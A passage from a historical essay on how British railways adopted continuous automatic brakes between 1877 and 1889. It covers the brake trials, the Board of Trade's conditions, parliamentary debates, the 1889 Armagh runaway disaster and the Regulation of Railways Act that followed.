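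In May and June 1877 the North Eastern Railway tested the Westinghouse automatic brake against the Smith vacuum brake and chose the Westinghouse. The average stop from 50 miles an hour took 15 seconds and 650 feet (about 217 yards), well inside the Commission's distance. *The Battle of the Brakes* gives only this one average, so it shows how quickly stopping had improved but not how much the two brakes differed.

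Captain Douglas Galton's 1878 experiments on the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway came too late to influence the Board's circular of 1877, but they explained many of the results recorded in the earlier trials. Galton used a van fitted with instruments that measured its speed, the pressure of the brake blocks, their drag on the wheels and the pull on the coupling. Westinghouse designed the recording apparatus.

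Galton found that friction between block and wheel rises as the train slows, so a pressure that is safe at high speed can lock the wheels at low speed. According to *Railway Brakes*, about a third of the pressure that locks them at 60 miles an hour is enough to lock them at 7. Friction also falls the longer the blocks stay on. In one run at constant speed and pressure, it dropped from 2,000 to 1,400 pounds in ten seconds. Once a wheel locks and slides, it grips the rail far less than it did just before. The best brake therefore presses very hard at first and eases off as the train slows, so that the wheels never quite lock.

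The Royal Commission had wrongly concluded that sliding wheels slowed a train more than turning ones. In the discussion of Galton's paper, the engineer J. Tomlinson said that he had disputed this at the time and that almost any engine driver would have known better. His company had ordered drivers in 1846 never to lock the wheels. The mistake does not undermine the distances measured at Newark, which did not depend on any theory of friction, but it shows that a public inquiry could get the mechanism wrong while people in the industry had it right.

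Galton also argued that a brake should remove as much speed as possible in its first seconds. A brake that cuts speed from 60 to 20 miles an hour in six seconds removes 89 per cent of the train's energy, while one that cuts it only to 40 removes 56 per cent. He did not examine the merits of automatic action, and he told companies to weigh durability and ease of repair for themselves. He warned that universal continuous brakes would raise questions about the strength of older carriages.

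### A distance or a design

The Commission reported in 1877 and was badly divided. According to Hansard, only four members signed its report without comment, and one refused to sign. Hansard also records a speaker that June describing the Commission as unanimous on the need for more brake power. The Commission proposed a legal limit of 500 yards on stopping distance "under all circumstances" and left the choice of brake to the companies.

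This performance requirement was harder to meet at higher speeds. On the Newark figures, a Westinghouse train could have met it on level track at up to about 67 miles an hour, a Smith vacuum train at up to about 50 and a hand-braked train at up to only 31. A company could therefore have complied by slowing its expresses instead of buying new brakes. Viscount Bury told the Lords in 1877 that speed was the real danger and that 40 miles an hour was the safe limit. But a hand-braked train travelling at 40 needed around 800 yards to stop, so it would still have needed better brakes to meet the requirement at that speed.

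Hills also affected stopping distances, because a descent of 1 in 100 reduces a train's deceleration by about a hundredth of g. That would lengthen the Commission's 275-yard stop by only about 30 yards but nearly double the stopping distance of a hand-braked train. Taken literally, "all circumstances" would also have included a broken coupling, and so ruled out every brake that was not automatic.

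Lord Henniker, speaking for the Board of Trade, told the Lords in March 1878 that the Board did not want to be responsible for whether every train in the country complied under different conditions. According to Hansard, he saw "many practical difficulties" in the limit. The Board could have made the rule easier to enforce by setting a speed, gradient and rail condition for tests, then testing a few ordinary trains from each company without notice.

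On 30 August 1877 the Board had instead sent the companies five conditions for a good continuous brake:

- It should stop trains efficiently, act instantaneously, and be easy for drivers or guards to apply.
- In an accident it should apply itself at once.
- Staff should be able to put it on and take it off easily on the engine and every vehicle.
- Staff should use it regularly in daily working.
- Its materials should be durable and easy to maintain.

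The first condition requires a result but sets no stopping distance, so a company could call almost any working brake efficient. The condition on materials has the same weakness. The one on daily working concerns how staff use a brake, and the London and North Western's practice shows why the Board included it. The company's rules reserved its chain brake for emergencies and required staff to test it at the first stop, but inspectors found that staff did not always test it. In August 1877 the crew of a train on that line were warned a mile before a place where some rails were up, but the train failed to stop in time, although the same type of brake had stopped a train in 479 yards at Newark.

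The requirements that every vehicle have a brake and that the brake apply itself in an accident in effect determined the design. They ruled out hand brakes, the chain brake and the simple vacuum brake, however quickly these stopped an intact train. *The Battle of the Brakes*, which favours the Westinghouse, says the conditions pointed almost directly to it and that at most one other brake met them all. But the Earl of Belmore, who had the first official returns in March 1879, counted three brakes that did. Even so, the conditions helped Westinghouse more than most suppliers.

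The Smith vacuum brake could roughly meet the Commission's limit from 50 miles an hour on level track, but it failed the Board's conditions because it was not automatic. A stopping test on an intact train does not show what happens when the train divides. The Board's case for the automatic condition therefore rested more on mechanical reasoning and accidents such as Morpeth than on the distances recorded at Newark. Uncoupling carriages from a moving train during the trials would have tested that case directly.

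### What the trials left unsettled

The Newark trials were too short to show how often a brake would go wrong in ordinary service. Even at ten miles each, the seventy runs would have totalled only 700 miles. In the first half of 1879, ten companies reported about 300 stops caused by faults in the Westinghouse apparatus over some two million miles, or about one every 6,600 miles. At that rate, a 700-mile trial would have had about a one in ten chance of revealing at least one such fault.

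Most of these stops lasted a few minutes, and many happened because staff did not yet know the equipment. An incident on the Caledonian Railway in December 1878 was closer to what opponents of automatic brakes feared. In dense fog near Wemyss Bay Junction, a driver tried to apply his brake lightly, but it went fully on and stopped the train between two signals. Before he could release it, a signalman let another train into the section, and the two trains collided, slightly injuring about thirteen passengers. The inspector blamed the signalman and the driver of the second train. That was fair, since the block system should have protected a stationary train whatever had stopped it, but the brake had still stopped the train where its driver did not intend.

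The trials also did not measure the cost of keeping brakes in repair. In 1876 Lord Colville priced the Smith vacuum brake at £50 for an engine and £15 for each vehicle, or £245 for a train like those at Newark. In 1879 a director priced an automatic brake at about £60 for an engine and £27 to £30 for each vehicle, or between £411 and £450 for a train of the same size, before the cost of fitting. Supporters of the Westinghouse expected its more durable parts to save money later. Only years of accounts from companies using each brake could show whether the savings would cover the difference in price.

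The Newark trials also did not test trains made up of carriages with different brakes, a difficulty that had also held back electric alarms. Through carriages from London to Inverness and Aberdeen ran over the lines of four or five companies. If those companies used different brakes, such as vacuum, compressed air or chain, a carriage passing from one line to another might have no working connection to the engine, and the crew would have to use hand brakes.

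## The companies' objections and twelve years of persuasion, 1877 to 1889

As companies fitted more carriages with different brakes, it became harder to settle on one. On 13 June 1879, almost two years after the Board of Trade issued its conditions, W. E. Baxter raised the matter in the House of Commons. He wanted the government to ensure, within a fixed and reasonable time, that every passenger vehicle had a continuous brake that met the conditions. The rules of the House prevented him from moving his resolution, so nobody voted, but the railway directors present set out most of the arguments that companies would use for the next ten years.

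Baxter mainly criticized the London and North Western, which carried about a tenth of the country's passengers. According to Hansard, he said that the company had fitted 600 brakes since the Board's circulars and that none met the conditions. Its chairman, Moon, had told shareholders that no man in his senses would risk a train with a self-acting brake. The Midland was using six kinds of brake, and the Caledonian had experimented for eight years without result.

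### Whether automatic brakes were safe

Hick, a London and North Western director, distrusted all automatic machinery because any part might have a hidden flaw. He preferred equipment that needed "the watchful eye of a skilful and careful man", and he knew of no better brake than his own company's chain brake. Colonel Makins, a director whose company had ordered an automatic brake, said even the Westinghouse brake had failed in ways that might have been serious.

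Arthur Peel, a former minister at the Board of Trade, replied that interlocking and the block system also failed sometimes, yet nobody proposed to do without them. He thought the brake failures were evidence against particular mechanisms, not against the principle. This argument holds only if a brake prevents more harm than its failures cause, and the later record mostly supports him on that. Automatic brakes did fail. In a discussion of Selfe's paper on railway brakes, a critic of the Westinghouse brake counted 352 burst hoses in the official return for the second half of 1886. According to Hansard, the Earl of Aberdeen told the Lords in 1882 that he had seen an automatic brake stop an express on a steep gradient against the driver's will.

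The failures of other brakes were worse. According to Hansard, the MP Francis Channing told the Commons in 1886 that the failure of a simple vacuum brake had caused the 1884 Penistone disaster, which killed 24 people. He also described London and North Western trains that had broken apart on slopes, at Wigan in 1884 and Birmingham in 1886, with no automatic brake to hold the runaway carriages. By then the company had given up on the chain brake. Lord Colville, chairman of the Great Northern, announced the change in July 1881, two years after Hick had praised the chain brake.

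Peel also mentioned a fear that staff would rely too much on "a magnificent instrument", and called this an odd reason for withholding one. The fear deserved a fuller answer, because a driver who trusts his brake may approach signals faster, and if it then fails without warning he is in more danger than a driver who never had it. The American chapter of 1879 on Catskill Archive used this argument against non-automatic brakes, saying that a brake that works 99 times in 100 inspires "fatal confidence". An automatic brake that leaks usually stops the train, so the crew learn of the fault. Nobody seems to have measured whether drivers with continuous brakes took more risks.

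Relying on several careful men was also dangerous. Peel described a London and North Western train that ran into a gap in the rails in 1877 despite a long warning. Afterwards some of its wheels were cold, some lukewarm and some hot, because four men had each put on their brakes at a different time.

Charles Beckett-Denison, another director, made the complaint about fair-weather trials. The complaint was sound. The chain brake was the best example, since it had stopped a train well enough at Newark but then did badly in daily use. Tennant, who also spoke about the passenger alarm in this debate, wanted the Board to test every brake in public before unbiased judges, because railway engineers championed their own favourites. Lord Richard Grosvenor of the London and North Western objected that the Newark trials had already shown all that a trial could.

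A month later, the North Eastern tested the Westinghouse brake near York, and the Board's secretary and two inspectors attended as the railway's guests. According to Hansard, Viscount Sandon, the President of the Board, told the Commons that their presence expressed no opinion on the brake. The Board could have answered Beckett-Denison's complaint by tracking ordinary trains fitted with each of the main brakes for a full year and publishing each brake's failures in the same form.

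### Whether to wait for something better

Tennant counted 40 or 50 kinds of brake in use or on trial, none of them perfect, and thought it unwise to compel any company to adopt one until it was clear which was "the brake of the future". Beckett-Denison warned that companies might commit themselves to a wrong course and be unable to reverse it. Sandon agreed, and expected even the best continuous brake of 1879 to be antiquated by 1890.

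He was mostly wrong, because the principle lasted even as makers kept improving the details. Lord Norton told the Lords in 1881 that makers had already improved on the Westinghouse three or four times. But in the discussion of Selfe's paper, from about 1887, an engineer quoted the view that only two brakes, the Westinghouse and the automatic vacuum, were likely to come into permanent use. Both applied themselves when a train divided, as the Board had asked in 1877. According to Hansard, Lord Sudeley, speaking for the Board in June 1883, said that experience since the circular had only confirmed the need for its conditions.

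A law based on the Board's conditions would have allowed all of those improvements, while a law that named one maker's brake in its 1879 form could have held them back. In the meantime, several companies fitted equipment that soon went out of date, such as the chain brake and the simple vacuum brake.

Knowles, who also spoke for the London and North Western, attached more importance to the block system. He had heard good engineers say that where companies applied it properly and men did their duty, the public was safer without continuous brakes. He may have been right that the block system mattered more, since inspectors in the early 1870s blamed far more accidents on the lack of block working than on poor brakes. But his argument depended on perfect working, which the railways did not have. In 1886 Channing gave examples of lines that companies reported as absolute block, although staff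 let trains into occupied sections under caution. Two excursion trains had collided at Chester under such an arrangement.

The block system also cannot stop carriages that break away on a hill. In 1887 Samuel Laing, chairman of the London and Brighton company, credited the fall in accidents on his line to the block system, interlocking and the Westinghouse brake together, and thought the brake had paid for itself five times over. The Earl De La Warr, who pressed for a law on brakes throughout the 1880s, read Laing's remarks to the Lords, according to Hansard. Laing was defending a purchase to his own shareholders, so the figure is probably generous, but his company had used the brake for several years, whereas Knowles was reporting other people's opinions.

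### Prices, responsibility and wording

Makins feared that if Parliament forced companies to buy brakes, the patentees would "double the price". His company was already waiting for automatic brakes that the maker could not deliver. This was a good argument against naming one patented brake or setting a short deadline, but a weaker one against a rule based on conditions that several makers could meet. Hansard records Colville saying in 1881 that a company could make its vacuum brakes automatic for £10 an engine and £5 a carriage, though he added that railway engineers thought the conversion spoiled the brakes. Since Parliament passed no such rule in these years, nobody found out what the patentees would have charged.

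The most common objection was about responsibility. Alexander Macdonald, an MP who wanted better brakes, warned that if the Board chose a brake, companies would respond to every later accident by saying that they had obeyed the Board. Hick and Tennant agreed, and Tennant called the companies' responsibility the best safeguard the public had. Makins, by contrast, asked the Board to indicate more closely which brake it preferred, because this would relieve the companies of embarrassment, even though the Board would be accepting "a serious amount of responsibility".

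That responsibility put little financial pressure on companies. Channing estimated in 1886 that they paid between a sixth of a penny and a halfpenny in compensation for each mile a train ran, which was less than 2 per cent of the running cost of 30 to 36 pence. He added that courts tried signalmen and drivers after fatal accidents, and asked when a director had ever been tried for neglecting a precaution. Parliament could in any case have required a brake and left companies liable for accidents, as they already were on new lines that inspectors had approved.

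Tennant's best objection was to the Board's wording. One condition said that a brake must be "instantaneously self-acting" in case of accident, but an axle can break without damaging the brake pipe, so no brake could act by itself in every accident. Viscount Bury told the Lords in 1883 that an experienced railwayman knew of no brake that met all the conditions. De La Warr replied that the Westinghouse did. Either could be right, depending on how literally a court read the conditions. Aberdeen had pointed out in 1882 that the Board could change a circular at any time, but not an Act. A clause requiring the brake to apply itself when a train divides or its pipe breaks would have removed most of the difficulty.

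Makins also argued that slow branch trains, which picked up and dropped off milk vans and horse boxes along the way, did not need the same brake as an express. Peel accepted this for lines where trains did not exceed 25 miles an hour. The later bills addressed this by letting the Board make exceptions.

### Why Sandon refused

Sandon accepted much of Baxter's case. He told the directors that a good deal of their success in making railways safer had come from outside pressure. Managers did not enjoy asking their boards for large sums, he said, and boards were reluctant to tell shareholders that their dividend would shrink. He also said the matter was too serious for Parliament to wait indefinitely.

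He still declined to legislate. He thought that publicity had worked for signalling, that a law would lock in the existing equipment, and that a legal minimum soon became the most anyone attempted. He believed that even a law setting only general conditions would weaken the directors' sense of responsibility and need "a whole army of new Government Inspectors" to enforce it. The Act of 1878, which made companies report on their brakes, had also been in force for only a year.

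George Bentinck, who spoke after him, said that this meant waiting for accidents and relying on shame. He added that the argument about tying companies to one improvement could be used against any railway law. This second point was strong, because the Board already enforced conditions on new lines and the companies had kept improving their signals. Bentinck then weakened his case by blaming most accidents on speed and comparing passengers on fast trains to lunatics.

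George Leeman, chairman of the North Eastern, had made a more practical case for the Board before Sandon spoke. He said the Board had asked for a principle rather than a particular brake, and his company had found a brake that met that principle. He quoted the engineer T. E. Harrison, who had at first been unsure which system to adopt but now agreed with the Board. But Leeman also said that one company could not decide what brake the others would use.

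Peel had also spoken against compulsion. He objected to the state managing railways and thought it should step in only if the companies moved too slowly. In the previous six months they had fitted about 3 per cent of their engines and 4 per cent of their carriages. At that pace they would have needed another ten years to fit the remaining four fifths of the carriages. Neither Peel nor Sandon said what pace would be too slow, which made it easy for ministers to put off the decision each year.

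Sandon's fear of a legal minimum remained untested, but most companies did not aim higher without one. Ten years later, two fifths of English rolling stock still fell below the standard the Board had set in 1877.

### What the companies had to report

The Railway Returns (Continuous Brakes) Act 1878 was a disclosure requirement modelled on the signalling Act of 1873. Every six months each company had to name its brake and state whether it was instantaneous and self-acting, whether staff could apply it to every vehicle, and whether they used it daily. It also had to count the engines and vehicles with and without continuous brakes, and report every time a brake failed when needed. When Lord Henniker introduced the bill, Lord Carlingford said, according to Hansard, that the returns would keep railway potentates under the public eye and show whether coercion was necessary.

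Henniker cited the progress of interlocking as his reason for optimism, saying that ten large companies had interlocked 75 per cent of their points by 1876. Sandon gave a range of only 44 to 56 per cent for the end of 1878. Unless they counted differently, one of them was wrong, so the ministers lacked a reliable record of the success they hoped to repeat.

The table brings together the figures that ministers and members of both Houses took from the brake returns.

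| Date | Stock counted | Some continuous brake | Brake meeting the conditions | No continuous brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1878 | UK carriages | about 20% | not given | about 80% |
| End of 1879 | UK carriages | 28% | not given | 72% |
| End of 1880 | UK carriages | 41% | 11% | 59% |
| September 1886 | UK engines and carriages | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| June 1889 | English rolling stock | 82% | 60% | 18% |
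| June 1889 | Scottish vehicles | 60% | not given | 40% |

In March 1880 Sandon told the House that the totals at the end of 1879 were 1,114 of 4,833 engines and 11,302 of 40,651 carriages. According to Hansard, he could not say that the companies had been as energetic as he wished, but he partly excused them because brakes were still improving. The following year, also according to Hansard, a minister confirmed that only 11 per cent of carriages had brakes that met the conditions and that only seven of ninety companies had adopted such brakes. De La Warr said that about a third complied by 1883, though it is unclear whether he meant a third of all stock or only of the stock that had continuous brakes.

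The figures for 1886 come from De La Warr and those for 1889 from a question by Channing, both in Hansard. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, by then President of the Board, accepted Channing's account as practically correct. Channing said that 18 per cent of English stock had no continuous brake and another 22 per cent had brakes that did not meet the conditions. Ireland was further behind. Of its four main companies, only the Great Southern and Western had a self-acting brake, fitted to one engine and six vehicles.

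The share of English stock without a continuous brake in 1889 was the same as the share for the whole country in 1886. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that progress had slowed well before every vehicle had a brake.

Measured only by equipment installed, brakes spread faster than interlocking had. The share of stock that met the Board's conditions rose by about seven percentage points a year between 1880 and 1886, against about two for interlocking in Sandon's figures. But many companies bought brakes that failed the conditions. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons in December 1878 that most of the carriages fitted that year had such brakes. In June 1880 Baxter counted 2,706 carriages fitted with them since June 1878, and Joseph Chamberlain, the new President of the Board, told him that his figures were fairly accurate, according to Hansard. If Baxter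 counted to the end of 1879, that was about two thirds of all the carriages fitted in those eighteen months.

This made the headline figure in the returns easy to misread. Colville defended the Great Northern in 1881 by pointing out that 90 per cent of its carriages had continuous brakes. De La Warr had just told the Lords that only 35 of them met the conditions, and by the end of 1882 the number had fallen to 14. The Board warned in a note printed with its totals that some of the brakes "very imperfectly" deserved the name of continuous, but a company could still report steady progress with brakes that the Board had advised against.

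### Why publicity worked less well than for signalling

A company that installed block signalling on a busy line made that line safer at once, whatever its neighbours did, but it gained much less from a good brake if its trains included other companies' carriages. The driver controls the brakes through a pipe or chain that runs from carriage to carriage, so one carriage without a matching connection can cut off every carriage behind it. Crews then fell back on the hand brakes, which were in a worse state than before, according to Catskill Archive.

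Leeman gave an example from his own line, where London and North Western carriages with the chain brake arrived at Leeds and Normanton and met North Eastern trains with the Westinghouse. Earlier in the debate, Peel had pointed to the through trains of the Great Northern, North Eastern and North British as proof that there was no difficulty. But companies could arrange a few regular expresses more easily than the whole exchange of carriages. De La Warr said in 1883, according to Hansard, that scarcely two railways had brakes that would work together. The Duke of Richmond answered that mixed trains had run for years and so could not be impossible, but this did not address how well they could stop.

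Counting carriages also overstated how many passengers had protection. If four fifths of all carriages had compatible brakes and staff made up trains of ten at random, only about one train in nine would have compatible brakes on every carriage. Companies kept the carriages of many trains together, so the real share must have been higher, but the returns did not show it.

Each company's best choice therefore depended on what the others chose. A company that bought early might have to pay for a second brake system if its neighbours preferred a different one. Channing said that some companies had fitted two or even three brakes to the same vehicle so that it could run on different lines. The London and North Western tried to avoid this in 1881 by looking for a standard coupling that would join carriages with any type of air brake. But a coupling could not make a compressed-air brake work from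 a vacuum, so the companies still had to agree on a system.

The London and North Western is another example of the harm caused by the lack of agreement. In June 1879 it had 2,052 carriages with the chain brake, more than any other company had fitted with a continuous brake of any kind. It later abandoned the chain brake for a simple vacuum brake, which also failed the Board's conditions. In 1886 nearly half its stock still had the chain brake, and Channing believed that the vacuum brake was substantially the same as the one that had failed at Penistone.

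When De La Warr praised the London and Brighton, Lord Stanley of Preston, President of the Board in 1887, replied that its lines were short and that it handled fewer through carriages from other companies. Although he recognised that other companies faced a harder task, he preferred to rely on "moral pressure". Such pressure is less effective on companies that each want the others to choose first than on a company that knows what to do but dislikes the expense.

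Baxter heard in 1879 that companies had stopped fitting brakes and were waiting "with folded hands" for Parliament to choose for them, though he did not know whether this was true. The totals do not show a general halt, since companies fitted 2,912 carriages in 1879, up from 2,441 the year before. Some may still have waited, and the government gave them reason to. In March 1879 it told the Lords that it was considering early legislation, but in June Sandon told the Commons that he would not legislate yet. A firm date and settled conditions would have let companies plan, even if the date was several years away.

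### The bills that failed

In 1880 Chamberlain told a deputation that if the companies defied public opinion, the government would have to show Parliament "how ridiculous is our position" and ask for more powers. The government did not ask for them until four years later.

De La Warr made the first attempt with a bill in February 1882. As Hansard describes it, the bill gave companies until 1 February 1885 to fit continuous brakes that met the Board's conditions, but did not specify a maker. It let the Board make exceptions and inspect rolling stock. It also made a company liable for any unsuitable vehicle on its line, even one that belonged to someone else, so each company would have had to refuse its neighbours' through carriages or press its neighbours to change them.

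Colville accepted in March that continuous brakes should now be compulsory, but not automatic ones, which many experienced engineers thought dangerous. The government did not oppose the bill, and the Lords gave it a second reading but rejected it at its committee stage, which Hansard's *Railways (Continuous Brakes) Bill* dates to 22 May. Colville moved the rejection while his company was still using a brake that the bill would have ruled out.

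In June 1883 Sudeley said that the Board would support a bill from De La Warr to make complying brakes compulsory. Three weeks later De La Warr had one ready, but Sudeley asked him to withdraw it because it was too late in the session, and promised a government bill for the following year. The promised Regulation of Railways Bill of May 1884 would have let the Board order a company to fit continuous brakes of an approved pattern within a set time, according to Hansard. This was a stronger power than the Board had been given over the passenger alarm.

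That bill failed for reasons that had little to do with brakes. Traders objected to its provisions on railway charges, and by late June Chamberlain was telling the Commons, as Hansard records, that a seriously opposed bill had poor prospects so late in the session. In 1885 the Board declined to promote any railway legislation, according to Hansard. Stanley said in 1886 that ministers now preferred to deal with brakes in a separate bill, but they did not introduce one.

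Channing's bill of 1886 covered brakes, couplings, overtime and other dangers to railway workers, who sent nearly 200 petitions in support. He introduced another bill in February 1888, and that May Hicks Beach promised to legislate on railway safety. By June, according to Hansard, Hicks Beach had no hope of introducing a bill that session. Hansard also records that when Channing asked him on 5 March 1889 for a date, Hicks Beach replied that he could not give one because other subjects had to come first.

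## The Armagh collision and the Act of 1889

Three months after Hicks Beach declined to give Channing a date for legislation, carriages from an excursion train ran away near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, and 80 people died. Eleven weeks later the Board of Trade had the power to order automatic brakes on every passenger train.

### How ten carriages ran away

Major-General Hutchinson, one of the inspectors, finished his report on 8 July 1889. As transcribed in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002), it describes a train taking about 940 people, roughly two thirds of them children, on a Sunday school outing to the seaside. The train had 15 vehicles, two more than its driver, Thomas McGrath, expected. McGrath had been a driver for only two years and had never driven on this line. He objected to the load at first, and the station master answered that other drivers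 did not grumble about excursions. James Elliott, the clerk in charge of the train, arranged for the engine of the next train to push from behind, but cancelled this when McGrath said he could manage without it.

Just outside Armagh the line climbs for about three miles, mostly at 1 in 75. The train left at 10.15 and stalled at 10.33, about 200 yards from the top. Elliott decided to send the first five vehicles to the next station, about a mile and a half away, and have the engine come back for the other ten.

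The train had a simple vacuum brake, which works only while the pipe is intact. When the front guard disconnected the pipe behind the fifth vehicle, he released the continuous brake on the ten vehicles behind it. Only a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones behind the wheels held them. As McGrath started, his engine rolled back by 12 to 18 inches and bumped the detached vehicles. They rode over the stone at the front, pushed against the last carriage and began to run downhill. The rear guard, Thomas Henry, had climbed down to lay more stones. He got back in but could not tighten the hand brake any further, even with two passengers helping.

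The regular train had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the excursion. Staff on this line still kept trains apart by time, with ten minutes between passenger trains, so nobody at Armagh knew that the excursion had stalled. The driver of the regular train braked from about 25 miles an hour to 5 before the runaway carriages hit his engine. They had run back a mile and a half and were travelling at perhaps 40 miles an hour. The collision happened on an embankment 46 feet high and wrecked the last three vehicles of the excursion. Hutchinson counted 78 dead and 260 injured, and the final death toll was 80.

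The regular train nearly caused a second disaster. It also had a simple vacuum brake, and the collision split the train into two parts, which rolled back towards Armagh until the driver and guard stopped them with hand brakes.

### What Hutchinson concluded

Hutchinson found that the immediate cause was too little braking on the ten detached vehicles. To test whether the hand brake could have held them, he repeated the manoeuvre on the same hill with the same engine, twelve of the original vehicles and three similar ones. The ten vehicles did not move when the engine bumped them, although nobody had put stones behind the rear wheels. He concluded that either Henry had not fully applied the hand brake or a passenger in his crowded compartment had turned the handle after he got out.

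Hutchinson gave Henry the benefit of the doubt and held Elliott most responsible. Elliott had not tested the hand brake before dividing the train, and he had called Henry away from it. The company's rules told a guard with a heavy train to stay in his van until he was sure that his brake would hold. Hutchinson also calculated that Elliott would have lost hardly any time by waiting for the regular train to push his train over the top of the hill.

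But Hutchinson's report also found that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. Disconnecting the pipe would have applied the brakes on all ten vehicles, or kept them on, whatever Henry did with his handle. The automatic brakes of the period slowly leaked off, so they could not have held the carriages on the hill indefinitely, but the conclusion is convincing because the bump came very soon after the guard uncoupled the train.

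Hutchinson was more cautious about the block system, which he thought would have made the collision less severe. Under it, the regular train would have been standing at Armagh, and the runaway carriages would have crossed 400 yards of level track before reaching it. He assumed that the carriages had already reached their top speed of about 40 miles an hour, at which friction and the partly applied brake cancelled the pull of the slope. On that assumption, they would have slowed to about 34 miles an hour on the level. A collision with a standing engine at that speed has a little over half the energy of one at a combined speed of 45 miles an hour. The block system would probably have saved lives at Armagh, though it could not have stopped the carriages from running down the hill.

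### What the accident did for each side

Elliott was the kind of man railway directors had in mind in 1879, when they argued that careful men with good equipment were enough. Hutchinson described him as having an excellent character and ten summers' experience in charge of excursions. Opponents of automatic brakes could still cite Hutchinson's experiment as evidence that a careful man with an ordinary hand brake could have held the carriages at Armagh. But the experiment showed what a hand brake could do when an inspector was watching, and the directors themselves distrusted trials held under such conditions.

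Supporters saw Armagh as a clear example of an accident that the automatic feature would have prevented. The accident did not show how often automatic brakes failed or stopped trains needlessly, which was also in dispute. That evidence had to come from companies that used them. In August, according to Hansard, Channing told the Commons that the London and Brighton company had published a list of serious accidents that its automatic brakes had prevented. A company's list of its own successes is weak evidence, but by then companies had fitted complying brakes to most English rolling stock and had not abandoned them as dangerous.

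The accident also showed how misleading the headline total in the brake returns could be, since the excursion train counted as having a continuous brake throughout. Hicks Beach confirmed that July (Hansard) that the train's owner, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the conditions. The company used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles.

The company had also received a specific warning. In 1878 Hutchinson had investigated a collision between two parts of a divided train on its line, and told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented the accident. The company replied that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake, but it was still using that brake eleven years later.

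### How one report came to decide the matter

Six days after the accident, Channing asked Hicks Beach to legislate at once. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach answered that he could not yet say whether an automatic brake would have made a difference. He said he would consider a bill that session if Hutchinson found that it would have. The government had just promised not to introduce new controversial measures, and he hoped this one would not count as controversial.

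Hutchinson therefore knew what would follow from his finding, and his report mentions the minister's promise. The inspectors had recommended automatic brakes for twelve years, so he was not a neutral judge. But anyone who understood the two brakes could check his reasoning, and he published the experiment that helped the other side.

The minister's test was a poor way to decide the question. The case for automatic brakes rested on years of accident reports, and it would have been as strong if a broken axle had caused the deaths at Armagh. Hutchinson's finding repeated what he had told the same company in 1878. The accident added little to the technical evidence, but it made delay much harder to defend. The 1879 American chapter reproduced on Catskill Archive had predicted that non-automatic brakes would last until "some not-to-be forgotten catastrophe" ended their use.

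Hicks Beach presented a bill on 15 July that also covered level crossings and the couplings between wagons, which killed many railway workers. Eight days later, according to Hansard, he told the House that there was "large and persistent opposition" to the coupling clauses and that he would drop them. A member still objected, so Hicks Beach withdrew the bill and introduced a shorter one on 30 July.

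By the second reading on 2 August, nobody in the Commons defended the simple vacuum brake. Hansard records one speech against the principle, from John Brunner, who thought passengers would be safer in the long run if officials left the choice of appliances to "those who understand them best". Another member, Molloy, worried that the clause was tied to particular kinds of brake and wanted the Board's powers to cover future inventions too. In the Lords, Lord Balfour partly answered both concerns. According to Hansard, he said the Board would not prescribe any brake by name and would accept every brake that met the conditions, as several in regular use already did. The bill became law on 30 August.

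### What the Board could order

The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* required a company to change its brakes or signals only if the Board ordered it to. Section 1 let the Board order a company to do any of three things: adopt the block system, interlock its points and signals, and use complying continuous brakes on all its passenger trains. Each order had to set a time limit and could include exceptions or modifications. Before making an order, the Board had to consider the nature and amount of traffic on the line and hear the company.

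Parliament took the brake conditions from the Board's circular of 1877, with some changes.

| Subject | Circular of 1877 | Act of 1889 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Efficient, instantaneous, and easy for drivers or guards to apply | Instantaneous, and drivers and guards can apply it |
| Acting by itself | Applies itself at once in an accident | Applies itself if the continuity of its action fails |
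| Vehicles | Goes on and comes off easily on the engine and every vehicle | Can act on every vehicle in the train, including those without passengers |
| Use | Regular use in daily working | The same |
| Materials | Durable and easy to maintain | The same |

The change in the second row met Tennant's objection to the circular's wording. An inspector could now test a brake by disconnecting the pipe. In the first row, Parliament dropped the undefined word "efficient" without substituting a stopping distance. A weak brake could therefore comply if it acted at once and applied itself when the train divided. Section 1 required a technique, in the form of a class of brakes, but left their stopping power to the companies.

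Under the Act, if a company disobeyed an order, the Board could take the company to the Railway and Canal Commission, a tribunal for railway disputes. The Act also let companies borrow beyond their normal limits to pay for the required work, and the new lenders could rank equally with existing lenders or ahead of them for repayment. According to Hansard, the Earl of Morley called this "a very strong" power, but accepted it because he presumed that only small, very poor railways would use it.

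### Orders, exemptions and delays

The Board gave notice under the Act in October 1889, and companies soon asked for exceptions. The Festiniog Railway, a small slate line in Wales, applied for an exemption. Its trains carried six or seven goods wagons in front of the passengers and 70 to 85 slate wagons behind them. Colonel Rich, the inspector whom the Board consulted, thought the company could fit brakes to its small carriages, despite the difficulty. But he accepted that loose slates would break the brake pipes on wagons that went into the quarries. According to Festipedia's *Day Log/1890-11-14*, the company expected to spend about £2,000. The final order, in December 1890, gave it a partial exemption, with a year to finish the block system and another year for interlocking and brakes.

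Larger companies had a similar problem with mixed trains, which carried both goods and passengers. Crews often put the goods wagons, which had no brake pipe, next to the engine, so the driver could not work the brakes on the carriages. In August 1890 Hicks Beach told Parliament, according to Hansard, that he had issued several orders but had postponed those for many of the main companies while inspectors discussed the matter with a committee of general managers. He added that most companies were preparing to comply anyway.

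The company responsible for Armagh received its order in November 1890, with 18 months to complete all three improvements. The Board authorised it to raise £60,220 for the work. Before it had a deadline, the company had been slow to improve its signalling, even after 80 people died on its own line. According to Hansard, it brought only 16 more of its 541 miles under the absolute block system during 1890, and it had interlocked 125 of 473 places by the end of the year.

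The Highland Railway in northern Scotland held out longest. The order it received in February 1891 gave it two and a half years to comply and required it to put goods wagons behind the carriages. Its supporters argued that nearly half the trains in the area were mixed and that the order would force the company to run fewer of them. According to Hansard's *Mixed Trains on the Highland Railway*, the directors also said that nearly 40 years of experience proved automatic brakes unnecessary there. Anthony Mundella, by then President of the Board, replied that the lack of continuous brakes had led to several accidents on that railway.

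The objection about service was serious, since people in thinly populated counties had few other ways to travel. Mundella offered to allow a limited number of mixed trains if the company put the carriages in front, where the driver could brake them. The Board extended the deadline to the end of 1893. In August 1894 the company still had not rearranged its trains, and Hansard records a minister hoping that it would obey without legal proceedings. By 1901 another minister believed that it was complying, although an MP who used the line disagreed (Hansard, 1901). The Board could now compel the company, but for at least part of that time it still relied on persuasion.

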